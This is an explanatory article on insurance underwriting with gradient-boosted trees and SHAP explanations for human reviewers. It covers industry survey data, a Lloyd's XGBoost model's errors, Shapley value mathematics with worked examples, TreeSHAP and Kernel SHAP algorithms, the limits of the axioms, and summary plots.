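# SHAP Explanations for Human Review of Insurance Underwriting Decisions

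## Insurance underwriting, boosted-tree models and the human reviewer

In underwriting, an insurer decides whether to insure an applicant and on what terms. In life and health insurance, the main outcomes are acceptance at the standard premium, acceptance with a loading (a surcharge for applicants the insurer judges riskier than standard) and refusal. Many insurers now run applications through software before an underwriter sees them, and some of this software includes a statistical model that recommends an outcome. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, are a common choice for this kind of data. The combined trees are hard for a person to interpret, so some developers add SHAP values, which divide the model's score among the applicant's data, and show them to the person who can change the decision. Whether SHAP values help that person catch the model's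 mistakes depends first on which cases the person sees, what data the model was trained on and what counts as a mistake.

### From the application form to a person

An application starts as a form, usually electronic, and some answers trigger further questions. LIMRA, a research body for the life insurance industry, gives the example of a form that adds a question about a medicine when pharmacy records show a prescription the applicant left out. The insurer also orders outside data. Klein and Li (2023), in *2022 Accelerated Underwriting Practices Survey Report*, asked 24 insurers what they used to set an applicant's risk class. The most common sources were the electronic application and driving records (92% each), followed by prescription histories (88%), an interview (71%) and data from MIB, an information exchange among insurers (67%).

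The application then goes to a rules engine, software that applies fixed rules, so the same answers always produce the same outcome. In *Machine Learning and XAI To Predict Underwriting Decision*, a 2023 presentation from Lloyd's of London, Yafei (Patricia) Wang describes the usual flow for life and health cases. The engine processes simple applications without human involvement. It passes the rest to an underwriter, who accepts the case, declines it or refers it to a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers). Wang's model is used at this second stage, on the cases the engine could not process.

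In American life insurance, most applications still go through a process in which an underwriter may review the file. In Gen Re's *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025), which covers 30 US insurers, about 12% of 2024 applications were eligible for a fully automated decision. Another 47% were eligible for accelerated underwriting, in which the insurer skips the medical exam or the blood and urine tests but an underwriter may still review the file. The remaining 41% went through traditional underwriting. The first two figures measure eligibility, which depends on product, age and sum insured, so they do not show exactly how many files a person reviewed. Munich Re's *2024 AUW Survey Results* measures human review more directly. Across 27 accelerated programmes, insurers on average accelerated 11% of cases with no human review, and they expected to underwrite 49% of their business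 automatically by 2030.

The people in the middle group exercise judgement. Just over half of Klein and Li's insurers ran what they called a hybrid programme, in which an underwriter reads health records or a doctor's statement and judges whether the applicant can skip the tests. They also work under time pressure. When Gen Re asked insurers for the top three goals of their underwriting programmes, 52% named a shorter time to issue and 17% named consistent decisions.

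### How many insurers use such models

The share of insurers that use boosted trees for underwriting is not known precisely, because published surveys mostly count "AI" or "predictive models". The most detailed count is rather old and comes from a 2023 survey of life insurers by fourteen US states. *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, reports that of 179 companies listed, 76 used AI or machine learning and 29 had a model in production for assigning underwriting risk classes. For that task, companies most often named ensembles, which combine many smaller models. Ensembles include both boosted trees and random forests, and the results do not count the two separately.

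NAIC also asked what role each model played in decisions. "Automation" meant that no person intervened, "augmentation" that the model suggested an answer and a person decided, and "support" that the model gave information without suggesting anything. Augmentation is the arrangement in which a reviewer would weigh a recommendation against its SHAP values. Of the 48 entries for risk-class models, 29 were automation, 6 augmentation, 3 support and 10 other. Augmentation and support were more common among models that feed decisions the insurer does not automate, with 8 and 11 entries out of 38. Respondents classed another 11 of those 38 as automation, which is odd given the question, so I would not rely heavily on the categories.

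Newer surveys suggest wider use but give less detail about the type of model. Gen Re found that about two-thirds of the insurers it surveyed used rules engines, predictive models or both. Lisay, in *AI adoption accelerates in life insurance underwriting*, reports that around 20% of the more than 100 executives in a 2026 Pacific Life survey called AI fully integrated into daily work, and a further 24% used it regularly as decision support. According to a summary on Mondaq, the Central Bank of Ireland found in March 2026 that about 85% of the insurers it surveyed used AI to some degree, mostly not autonomously. That survey covered every part of the business and focused on generative AI, meaning systems that generate text and similar content. *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), from the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, found that nearly two-thirds of 347 European insurers use generative AI,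 but this is not evidence about boosted trees.

### How boosted trees arrive at a rating class

A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. The first question might be whether the applicant's body mass index is above 32 and the next, for applicants above 32, whether they take insulin. Every route through the questions ends in a leaf, which holds a number. A small tree is easy to read but usually predicts poorly, and a very large one can memorise its training cases.

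Gradient boosting gets its accuracy from many small trees in sequence. Take a model that only has to predict whether an underwriter would decline an applicant. It starts from one constant for everybody. The algorithm then computes each training applicant's error, which under the usual loss function is the true answer (1 for decline, 0 otherwise) minus the predicted probability. It fits a small tree to those errors, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the running score, recomputes the errors and fits the next tree. After M rounds the score is

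F(x) = F₀ + η·f₁(x) + η·f₂(x) + … + η·f_M(x)

where x stands for the applicant's data, F₀ for the starting constant, each f for one tree and η for the fraction, called the learning rate. XGBoost, the implementation that Wang used, also takes the curvature of the loss into account when it sets the numbers in the leaves.

The score F is the log-odds of the predicted probability p, meaning the logarithm of p/(1−p). The model adds its trees on this scale because their sum can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^−F) converts the score back to a probability.

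The same contribution in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts, which matters to anyone who has to interpret it. In Wang's training data, underwriters had declined 637 of 8,821 applicants, or 7.2%, which is a log-odds of about −2.55. Suppose that an applicant's high blood pressure adds 1.2 (an invented figure) to that score. The score rises to −1.35 and the probability of a decline to about 21%. If a second condition adds another 1.2, the probability rises to about 46%. The first increase is about 13 points and the second about 26.

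With several rating classes, boosting normally keeps a separate running score for each class and grows a separate tree per class in every round. To turn the scores into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The class with the highest probability becomes the recommendation. Wang's model has 19 classes: standard, sixteen loadings from 25% to 400% in steps of 25 percentage points, one class for anything above 400%, and decline. Each applicant therefore has 19 scores, and any explanation of a score has to name its class. The standard loss function also ignores the order of the classes. It penalises a low probability on the class the underwriter chose, regardless of whether the rest of the probability went to the neighbouring loading or to a decline.

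### The Lloyd's model and its errors

Wang trained ten kinds of model on 8,821 cases and tested them on 2,206 others. XGBoost did best, classifying 81.1% of the test cases correctly. Random forests reached 77.4% and a single decision tree 69.1%. Logistic regression, the traditional statistical tool for such problems, reached only 38.8%, but that comparison deserves little weight. Standard cases make up 38.8% of the test set, and the other scores for logistic regression also match those of a model that predicts "standard" every time. The logistic regression was probably badly set up, and a carefully built one might come much closer to XGBoost.

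XGBoost was right on 99.5% of the training cases, 18 points higher than on the test cases. This gap is a sign of overfitting, which means the model partly memorised the training cases as well as learning the patterns in them. It also learned from any inconsistent or mistaken decisions in the training files.

The 81.1% figure also doesn't show which mistakes the model makes. Wang reports recall and precision for each class. The model declined 71.6% of the 183 applicants whom underwriters declined (its recall for "decline"), and underwriters declined 81.9% of the applicants whom the model declined (its precision). The counts in the table below are calculated from these percentages and those for the standard class, and do not appear in the presentation.

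| | Underwriters chose it | Model chose it | Both chose it | Model missed it | Model chose it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 855 | 940 | 802 | 53 | 138 |
| Decline | 183 | 160 | 131 | 52 | 29 |

If the insurer had followed the model, it would have covered roughly 52 applicants whom the underwriters declined and refused roughly 29 to whom they offered cover, perhaps with a loading. The standard row matters as much commercially, because about 138 applicants whom underwriters had loaded or declined would have paid the standard premium.

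Wang concludes that most wrong predictions are small differences between loadings, and that only 55 cases (2.5% of the test set) fell in an "incorrect bucket". She does not define the bucket, but it cannot include every confusion between decline and the other classes (81 cases) or every confusion between standard and non-standard (191 cases). The model made about 417 errors, and nearly half of them changed whether the applicant would get standard terms. Many of those errors may still be slight, such as a 25% loading instead of none. The per-class counts are a better guide for a reviewer than the 81.1% accuracy or the 55 cases.

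We can learn almost nothing about the model's accuracy from the smallest classes. The model misclassified both test applicants with a 325% loading and correctly classified the only one with a 375% loading.

### What the model was trained to predict

The model learned to reproduce past underwriting decisions, and the test counts any disagreement with the earlier underwriter as an error. Nobody checked whether the applicant later fell ill or died. Wang notes that a loading indicates riskiness and that underwriters do not calculate it from a formula, so two competent underwriters could reasonably differ by a class or two. The model's answer may therefore be better than the underwriter's in some of the 417 "errors", and some of the 1,789 "correct" answers may repeat an underwriter's mistake.

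Other insurance models have different targets. *Applying Machine Learning to Life Insurance* (2022) describes models that predict incidence and morbidity rates directly, for use in pricing. *Accurate and Interpretable Machine Learning for Transparent Pricing of Health Insurance Plans* (2020) predicts medical costs for employer groups and reports a smaller average gap between predicted and actual costs than with actuarial models. *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods* (2019) uses boosted trees to set premiums and reports that boosting was the only tree method to improve on insurers' usual regression model. The error in models like these is the difference between a prediction and an actual outcome, such as a claim or a bill.

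I think the case for training insurers' models on outcomes instead of past decisions is weaker than it looks. Deaths can take years to occur, and an insurer never sees the claims of people it declined, so its outcome data can't show which refusals were wrong. Cost data can also mislead. The 2020 health paper cites earlier findings of racial bias in commercial models that predict cost.

Even those who monitor mortality in accelerated programmes often rely on underwriting judgement. In the Society of Actuaries' *Accelerated Underwriting*, analysts at Munich Re describe data on more than 33,000 lives from two kinds of random check. In a random holdout, the insurer gives the full tests to some applicants who qualified to skip them. In a post-issue audit, it gathers more evidence after issuing the policy. The analysts count how many applicants were put in the wrong risk class and use that to estimate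 future deaths. The two checks give different estimates. Klein and Li's insurers estimated the extra mortality of accelerated business in 2022 at 17% on average from holdouts and 9% from audits, though fewer companies supplied the audit figure.

### The reviewer's task

A reviewer is the person, usually an underwriter, who can accept the model's recommendation, change it or escalate the case. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation. Overreliance is accepting a recommendation that is wrong. Overriding a recommendation that was right reduces accuracy just as much, so the reviewer must tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Neither a high nor a low override rate is evidence that the reviewer does this well.

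Wang's numbers show how easily review can do harm. A reviewer who accepted every recommendation would match the old decisions in 1,789 of the 2,206 test cases. If the reviewer instead corrected half of the 417 errors but also overturned 15% of the correct recommendations, review would fix about 208 cases and spoil about 268, leaving the insurer about 60 cases worse off than with no review.

The usefulness of explanations also depends on which files the reviewer sees. An insurer might send only recommended declines to a person, since a refusal is the harshest outcome for an applicant. In Wang's test set, the reviewer would then see 160 files, 29 of them wrongly recommended for decline. Explanations could not help with the 52 missed declines, because the model recommended cover and the reviewer would never see those files. For the 160 files, an explanation is useful if it helps the reviewer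 tell the 29 wrong recommendations from the 131 correct ones.

In live underwriting, nobody knows which files are the 29. Researchers can measure overreliance in an experiment because they know the right answers. An insurer has, at best, an earlier underwriter's decision, a second opinion based on fuller evidence, or a claim many years later. The same override can look right by one of these and wrong by another.

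Underwriters worry about who will be able to do this work. Mohammed, Rengachary and Chittal (2026), in *Inside the Study*, collected more than 400 written responses at an industry conference session and used AI to sort them into themes. The respondents expected software to take the routine cases and people to handle exceptions and validate decisions. They also feared deskilling, because new underwriters develop their judgement on routine cases. These opinions come from one session and do not measure any loss of skill. But a reviewer who has rarely underwritten a case unaided has less experience to draw on when a recommendation looks right but is wrong.

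## How SHAP splits one prediction among its inputs

SHAP divides a model's score among its inputs using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to determine how much each player should receive of a payoff that several players earn together. The rule has since become a central concept in cooperative game theory, with uses in economics and politics (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*).

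A player's contribution is hard to measure because it depends on who has already joined. Suppose Ann would earn 10 alone, Ben would earn 20 alone, and the two would earn 50 together. If Ann starts and Ben joins her, Ann adds 10 and Ben adds 40. If Ben starts, he adds 20 and Ann adds 30. Shapley's method averages each player's contribution over all possible orders, so Ann receives 20 and Ben receives 30. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, later described a player's value as the amount the player can expect to add to a randomly formed group.

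For M players, the share of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the payoff a group S can earn, |S| is the number of its members, and the sum runs over every group that does not include i. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when all the players line up at random. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, get this probability by counting. There are M! possible orders. In |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! of them, the members of S stand before i and everyone else stands behind.

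Shapley proved that no other rule meets all four of the following conditions. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the whole payoff. Symmetry means that two players who add the same amount to every group receive equal shares. The null-player condition means that a player who never adds anything receives nothing. Additivity means that when the payoffs of two games with the same players are combined, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the separate games.

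### Inputs in place of players

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated a model's inputs as the players and its score as the payoff, an idea Sarpong and Commey trace to earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods shared one form, a starting value plus one number per input, and that Shapley values are the only numbers of that form with three properties. Local accuracy requires the numbers and the starting value to add up to the score. Missingness requires an absent input to get zero. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, its number must not fall.

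In this setting, v(S) is the model's average score when only the inputs in S are known. A trained model normally needs a value for every input, so the software fills in the unknown ones. When inputs are correlated, the method used to fill them in affects the result. v is the base value, the model's average output, when no inputs are known, and the applicant's actual score when all of them are. A SHAP value is one input's share of the difference between these two scores.

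### One applicant in full

This example uses an invented applicant and a model that predicts whether an underwriter would decline the case. The model's three inputs are HbA1c (A), a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months; body-mass index, or BMI (B); and age (C). The scores below are the log-odds of a decline.

| Known inputs | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −2.0 |
| A | −1.2 |
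| B | −1.6 |
| C | −1.9 |
| A and B | 0.2 |
| A and C | −1.0 |
| B and C | −1.5 |
| A, B and C | 0.4 |

The base value is −2.0 and the applicant's score is 0.4, so SHAP divides the difference of 2.4 among the three inputs. The inputs can be added in six orders, and in each order SHAP credits each input with the change in the score when it is added.

| Order of arrival | HbA1c (A) | BMI (B) | Age (C) |
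|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| A, C, B | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| B, A, C | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B, C, A | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C, A, B | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| C, B, A | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

Shapley's formula gives the same result without listing the orders. HbA1c adds 0.8 when it comes first and 1.9 when it comes last, each with a weight of 1/3. It adds 1.8 after BMI alone and 0.9 after age alone, each with a weight of 1/6. The weighted sum is 1.35. The three SHAP values add up to 2.4, as efficiency requires. A reviewer's screen might show them as bars leading from −2.0 to 0.4.

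### Log-odds are not percentage points

On the probability scale, the base value of −2.0 is about 12% and the applicant's score of 0.4 is about 60%, so the inputs together raise the probability of a decline by 48 percentage points. HbA1c's apparent contribution to that rise depends on the order in which the reviewer adds the bars to the base value. In the order HbA1c, BMI, age, the probability goes from 12% to 34%, 56% and 60%, and HbA1c appears to add 22 points. In the opposite order, it goes from 12% to 14%, 28% and 60%, and HbA1c appears to add 32 points. The two figures differ because the curve that converts log-odds into probabilities is steepest around 50%.

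Contributions are safer to express as changes in odds than in probability, because each one multiplies the odds by the same factor regardless of the order in which they are added. A contribution of 1.35 multiplies the odds of a decline by e^1.35, or about 3.9. BMI multiplies them by about 2.5 and age by about 1.2. The three contributions together multiply the odds by about 11, from 0.14 to 1.49.

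The base value can also be misread. It is an average of log-odds, and converting it to a probability does not give the average applicant's chance of a decline. If two background applicants have log-odds of −4 and 0, the base value is −2.0, which converts to 12%. Their probabilities of a decline are about 2% and 50%, which average 26%.

Software documentation follows the same rule of adding first and converting afterwards. An older XGBoost manual page, Debian's *predict.xgb.Booster.Rd*, describes the contributions for a yes-or-no outcome as log-odds deviations from a bias term, which serves as the base value. The *SHAP reference* from DataRobot, a machine-learning software vendor, tells users to transform a base value taken from one of the company's charts before adding the SHAP values. An insurer that skips this step on its own screens could show a base value of 12% next to contributions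 in log-odds, and the reviewer could not add them up.

### What HbA1c and BMI do together

In a model that only adds up weighted inputs, such as logistic regression, the order of arrival makes no difference if the inputs are independent. Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP value is then the input's coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Trees can also learn interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on another.

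In the example, HbA1c alone raises the score by 0.8 and BMI alone raises it by 0.4. If the two effects simply added up, the score with both known would be −0.8. It is 0.2, so the pair has an interaction of +1.0:

v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none) = 0.2 + 1.2 + 1.6 − 2.0 = 1.0

The interaction is also 1.0 when age is known. HbA1c and age have a small interaction of 0.1, and BMI and age have none.

SHAP gives half of each interaction to each partner. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, define SHAP interaction values, which show these halves separately from what each input does by itself (its main effect). For this applicant they are:

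| | Main effect | Half of A–B interaction | Half of A–C interaction | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HbA1c (A) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.35 |
| BMI (B) | 0.40 | 0.50 | – | 0.90 |
| Age (C) | 0.10 | – | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The equal split comes from the axioms; nothing in the model assigns half of the interaction to BMI. Sarpong and Commey set out the argument. Any game is a sum of simple games, each with a payoff that appears only when every member of a particular group is present. The null-player rule gives nothing to players outside the group, while symmetry and efficiency force equal shares among its members. By additivity, each player's total is the sum of its shares across the simple games. Here the simple games have payoffs of 0.8, 0.4, 0.1, 1.0 and 0.1, which add up to 2.4.

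In the table of orders, BMI adds 0.4 to this applicant's score when HbA1c is unknown and 1.4 when HbA1c is known. The SHAP value of 0.90 is the average, which a reviewer could easily misread as the amount by which BMI raises this applicant's score. Ordinary SHAP bars do not show the interaction between BMI and HbA1c, which an underwriter who regards obesity as much more serious in an applicant with diabetes would want to see.

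Lundberg and colleagues tested whether people find the equal split natural. They showed 34 people a small decision tree that gave a disease risk of 80 to someone with both fever and cough, against an average of 20, and asked them to divide the 60-point difference between the two symptoms. An equal split was the most common answer. This is fairly weak support, because the participants were online workers with no required expertise, and people might also choose an even split when they have no reason to favour either symptom.

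### One set of SHAP values for each rating class

For a model with several rating classes, Sarpong and Commey define the explained function as the score of one chosen class, before its conversion into a probability. XGBoost returns an array with a row for each applicant, a layer for each class and a column for each input, plus one column for the base value. The Lloyd's model has 19 classes, so it would yield 19 sets of SHAP values for each applicant. If it had 20 inputs, that would be 380 values.

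Even when the screen names the class, the sign of a SHAP value can mislead. Suppose HbA1c adds 0.6 to the score for "decline" and 0.9 to the score for a 200% loading. The SHAP value for "decline" is positive, but HbA1c makes a decline less likely relative to the loading, because it multiplies the ratio of the probability of a decline to that of the loading by e^−0.3, or about 0.74. An input that raised all 19 scores by the same amount would not change any of the probabilities.

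A display that compares two classes avoids this problem. By additivity, subtracting one class's SHAP values from another's gives the SHAP values of the difference between the two scores. A reviewer choosing between a decline and a 200% loading could then see which inputs favour the decline over the loading. These differences are closer to the actual decision than the values for "decline" alone.

XGBoost can build separate trees for each class or trees whose leaves hold one number for each output. Version 3.3.0 added exact SHAP values and interaction values for the second kind (XGBoost, 2026). The developers still class the trees themselves as experimental in the *3.4.1 Patch Release (Aug 14, 2026)* notes, so an insurer would need a good reason to use them in live underwriting.

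### TreeSHAP, leaf by leaf

The worked example needed eight scores, one for each combination of inputs. Each further input doubles the number of combinations, so 20 inputs have about a million and 100 have about 10³⁰. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, computes exact SHAP values for a tree model without scoring every combination. It works through one tree at a time and adds the results. Additivity permits this because the model's score is the sum of its trees' scores.

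In an invented example, a model grows one of its trees on 1,000 applicants. The tree first splits on whether HbA1c is above 6.5%. The 800 applicants at or below that level go to a leaf with the value −0.1. The tree splits the other 200 on whether BMI is above 32. The 100 at or below 32 go to a leaf with the value 0.2, and the 100 above it go to a leaf with the value 0.6. The applicant whose prediction is to be explained is above both thresholds and ends in the leaf with the value 0.6.

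TreeSHAP follows every path, including those the applicant does not take. For each input on a path, it tracks two fractions. The first, used when the input is known, is 1 if the applicant's value leads towards the leaf and 0 if it leads away. The second, used when the input is unknown, is the share of training applicants who took that branch. For any combination of known and unknown inputs, a leaf contributes its value multiplied by one fraction for each input on its path. Inputs not on the path do not affect the leaf's contribution.

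| Leaf | Value | HbA1c: known / unknown | BMI: known / unknown | To HbA1c | To BMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HbA1c 6.5% or below | −0.1 | 0 / 0.8 | not on path | +0.08 | 0 |
| HbA1c above 6.5%, BMI 32 or below | 0.2 | 1 / 0.2 | 0 / 0.5 | +0.04 | −0.06 |
| HbA1c above 6.5%, BMI above 32 | 0.6 | 1 / 0.2 | 1 / 0.5 | +0.36 | +0.18 |
| Total | | | | +0.48 | +0.12 |

In the last leaf, making HbA1c known raises its fraction from 0.2 to 1, a difference of 0.8. BMI's fraction is 0.5 if HbA1c becomes known first and 1 if BMI is already known, which averages 0.75. The leaf therefore gives HbA1c 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.36. The leaf at −0.1 also contributes, though the applicant never reaches it. Knowing HbA1c rules that leaf out, and removing its negative value raises the score by 0.08. The totals add up to 0.60, the difference between the tree's average output of 0 and the value of the applicant's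 leaf.

Averaging over the orders is easy when a path has only two inputs. On longer paths, the algorithm saves work because a combination's weight in Shapley's formula depends only on its size. The algorithm keeps one running total for each size, so a path with ten inputs needs 11 totals instead of 1,024 separate combinations. It updates these totals at every split, and if a path splits on the same input twice, it removes the earlier entry. At the leaf, it takes out one input at a time to find what that input adds to the rest.

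Lundberg and colleagues report that the direct method's running time is proportional to T·L·2^M, where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and M the number of inputs. TreeSHAP's running time is proportional to T·L·D², where D is the depth of the deepest tree, so it no longer grows exponentially with the number of inputs. They report that TreeSHAP took 0.08 seconds for an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 inputs.

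An older shortcut, the Saabas method, takes even less computation. It follows the applicant's path through the tree and credits the input at each split with the change in the average output, which amounts to using one order of arrival. Lundberg and colleagues show that this can lower an input's share when the model relies on that input more. In the fever and cough tree, which splits on fever first, the Saabas method gives 20 points to fever and 40 to cough. They then changed the tree so that cough alone also adds a little risk. The new tree splits on cough first, and the Saabas method gives cough only 25 points and fever 40. SHAP raises cough's share from 30 points in the first tree to 35 in the second.

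This version of TreeSHAP fills in unknown inputs using the training counts stored in the tree. Another version uses a separate sample of background data, and a simple implementation compares every applicant with every background row. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes a method that avoids these comparisons by grouping the background rows by which splits on a path they satisfy, counting each group once and looking up the result for each applicant. For the 2,206 test cases from Lloyd's and a background sample of 1,000, the work would scale with about 3,200 rows instead of 2.2 million pairs. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) adapts the method to deeper trees.

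### Kernel SHAP, for models that are not trees

Kernel SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, needs no access to the inside of the model. It picks combinations of known inputs, fills in the rest, runs the model and records the score. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the score from which inputs were known, and the coefficients are the SHAP values. The regression must match the base value and the applicant's score exactly. Every other combination S receives the weight

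(M − 1) / [ C · |S| · (M − |S|) ]

where C is the number of combinations of the same size as S. Very small and very large combinations get the highest weights, because they isolate what one input does by itself or on top of nearly everything else. With 20 inputs, a combination with one known input counts nearly 50,000 times as much as a combination with ten.

In the three-input example, the six intermediate combinations all have a weight of 1/3, and the regression returns 1.35, 0.90 and 0.15. Kernel SHAP is exact when it uses every combination. Sarpong and Commey regard exact calculation as generally infeasible above about 20 inputs, so in practice the method samples combinations, which adds sampling noise to the results. The software also has to run the model separately for each sampled combination. If it tries 2,000 combinations and fills in the unknown inputs from 100 background applicants,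 it makes 200,000 predictions to explain one decision.

An insurer that has the model file for a boosted-tree model has little reason to choose Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP is useful when a vendor lets the insurer query the model but not inspect it, or when the recommendation comes from trees combined with another kind of model.

### Faster and more accurate algorithms in 2026

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) replaces the totals for each size of combination with a different average. Suppose that every other input is known with probability p. The average amount an input adds then depends on p, and averaging it over all p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value. In the last leaf of the small tree, BMI's fraction is on average 0.5 + 0.5p. The average of this over p is 0.75, the same as before.

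For a tree, the amount to be averaged is always a polynomial in p, so a few well-chosen values of p are enough to compute the average exactly. Wettenstein and colleagues use eight values, which give the exact average for paths with up to 16 different inputs. On longer paths, the error in their tests was too small to affect the stored result.

On an ordinary processor, the new method ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as XGBoost's existing TreeSHAP, with a median of 3.84, across 12 models built from public datasets. None of the datasets was about insurance. The speedup was larger for pairwise interaction values, between 3.8 and 58 times on the ten models where the existing method finished in time. On graphics processors, the new method was slower for interactions in three of 11 comparisons.

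The absolute times matter more for underwriting. One of the models had 1,000 trees and 14 inputs from census records, which makes its data at least roughly similar to an application file. Explaining 1,000 people took 7.8 seconds with the old method and 1.3 with the new one. Even the old method took only about 8 milliseconds per person, which would hardly delay a reviewer. Computing interaction values for 100 people took 32.5 seconds with the old method and 2.4 with the new one, which cut the time per person from about a third of a second to a fortieth. Computing time is therefore no longer a good reason for insurers to leave interactions off the reviewer's screen.

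Accuracy has improved as well. TreeSHAP adds and subtracts large numbers that nearly cancel, so rounding errors can grow as trees get deeper. In Wettenstein and colleagues' hardest test, its values stopped adding up reliably to the score once trees were more than 32 levels deep, while the new method's values stayed stable. Li, Yu and Low (2026) found a larger gap for Linear TreeShap, a faster variant from 2022. In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, they report that its numerical error was up to 10¹⁵ times that of their own algorithm, partly because their algorithm's error was so small. Most insurers should see little change in their SHAP values, because boosted models usually use shallow trees.

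XGBoost adopted the new algorithm in June 2026, according to its *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)* release notes. An insurer that upgrades will use it when running the same commands as before. Recomputing some old explanations to check that they match would still be sensible, particularly if the insurer keeps SHAP values on file with each decision.

### What the axioms guarantee

Efficiency guarantees that the base value and the SHAP values add up to the model's score. This provides a check on the software, since a mismatch means that something went wrong in the calculation or the display. The uniqueness proof shows that no other division meets the same conditions, but only once someone has decided what v(S) means. Sarpong and Commey stress that the axioms do not settle that choice.

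They also do not guarantee that the SHAP values describe how the model behaves when an input changes. A second model with no interactions, in which HbA1c always adds 1.35, BMI 0.90 and age 0.15, would produce the same bars for this applicant. Without HbA1c, that model's score falls to −0.95, a 28% chance of a decline, while the score in the worked example falls to −1.5, or 18%. The reviewer can't tell from the bars which model is in use, because they reduce eight scores to three SHAP values and a base value.

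Li and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. They compare groups of inputs by how high the score is when only the group is known and how low it is when only the other inputs are known. When there are more than three inputs, the values from any method that obeys additivity cannot rank some pairs of groups more reliably than a coin toss. The proof does not show how often such pairs would affect a real underwriting case.

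*Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) objects to explaining a prediction as a sum. In its example, a SHAP display breaks a mortality score of 4 into 2.5, 0.5, 3 and −2. A user who sees only these numbers has no idea why they should be accepted or why adding them makes sense in medicine, so the survey calls the display a black-box explanation of a black-box prediction. The objection is fair for that user. An underwriter, however, knows what HbA1c measures and can at least ask whether it should have the largest bar, although the answer has to come from medical evidence outside the model.

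The axioms don't require the score to be right. Suppose an applicant's true HbA1c is normal, but a laboratory entered another patient's result. The model scores the file at 0.4, and the SHAP values still add up to exactly 0.4. They would also add up to the model's score if the result were correct but the model had learned to copy past underwriters who were too harsh on applicants with diabetes.

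## Explaining one decision and summarising the whole model

The SHAP values for one applicant form a per-decision explanation, or local explanation, of why the model gave that person their score. An insurer can also combine SHAP values for thousands of applicants into a whole-model summary, or global explanation, of what the model generally relies on.

A reviewer mainly needs the per-decision explanation, because the decision concerns one file. An applicant who asks why the insurer refused cover also needs it, in plain words. A model validator, who tests the model on the insurer's behalf, usually starts with the summary of the whole model to see whether the inputs matter in the way medical evidence suggests, then opens individual cases that look odd. A regulator may need the per-decision explanation to investigate a complaint about a single decision, or the summary to investigate a suspicion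 that the insurer treats a group unfairly.

### Reading one applicant's chart

The usual chart for one applicant is the waterfall plot, which draws the SHAP values as bars leading from the base value to the applicant's score. Bars pointing right show inputs that raise the score, and bars pointing left show inputs that lower it. According to the manual page for SHAP's *waterfall plot*, the grey text beside each input's name gives the applicant's value for that input.

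An average score can result from large effects that cancel out. Tan, in *Py*, a tutorial for the Actuaries Institute, explains one policyholder's predicted claims cost of $14,959, only 13% above the average of $13,189. Her age raised the prediction a great deal, but not smoking lowered it by nearly as much, leaving a net increase of about $1,400. Her BMI added about $1,300, and having no children offset most of that. A reviewer who saw only the prediction would take this for an ordinary case, although correcting a mistake about her smoking would change the prediction considerably.

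### How an average hides a rare diagnosis

The simplest summary of the whole model ranks inputs by their mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average size of an input's SHAP values across applicants, ignoring sign. If the signs were kept, an input that added 0.2 for half of the applicants and subtracted 0.2 for the other half would average zero and seem unimportant.

Suppose that a rare diagnosis adds 3.0 to the log-odds of a decline for the 1% of applicants who have it. For everyone else, its absence lowers the score by 0.03. The mean absolute value is

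0.01 × 3.0 + 0.99 × 0.03 ≈ 0.06

BMI, with an average contribution of 0.2, ranks well above the diagnosis. Yet for an applicant who starts at the base value of −2.0, the diagnosis raises the probability of a decline from 12% to 73%, while a BMI contribution of 0.2 raises it to 14%. The ranking places the diagnosis among the minor inputs even though it decides the case for the few people who have it.

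A stronger effect would do little to raise the diagnosis in the ranking. To match BMI, the diagnosis would have to add about 10 to the log-odds of a decline, multiplying the odds by about 22,000, assuming the small reduction for applicants without it grew in proportion.

This is a serious weakness in underwriting, where many of the most important medical conditions are rare. A chart may also leave them out. According to the manual page for SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, the software shows ten inputs by default and orders them by mean absolute value. With dozens of rare conditions on the application form, a validator who kept the default might not see any of them. The page suggests ordering by the largest absolute value instead, which would give the diagnosis a value of 3.0. But one applicant's mistyped blood pressure could then put an input at the top, so validators would do well to look at both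 orderings.

### Beeswarm, dependence and cohort plots

A beeswarm plot shows each applicant individually, whereas the ranking averages over them. Each input has a row, and each applicant is a dot on that row, positioned by the input's SHAP value for that applicant. Dots pile up where many applicants have similar SHAP values. Colour shows the input's own value, normally red for high and blue for low. In a plot of 1,000 applicants, the rare diagnosis would appear as a dense pile just left of zero and about ten dots far to the right.

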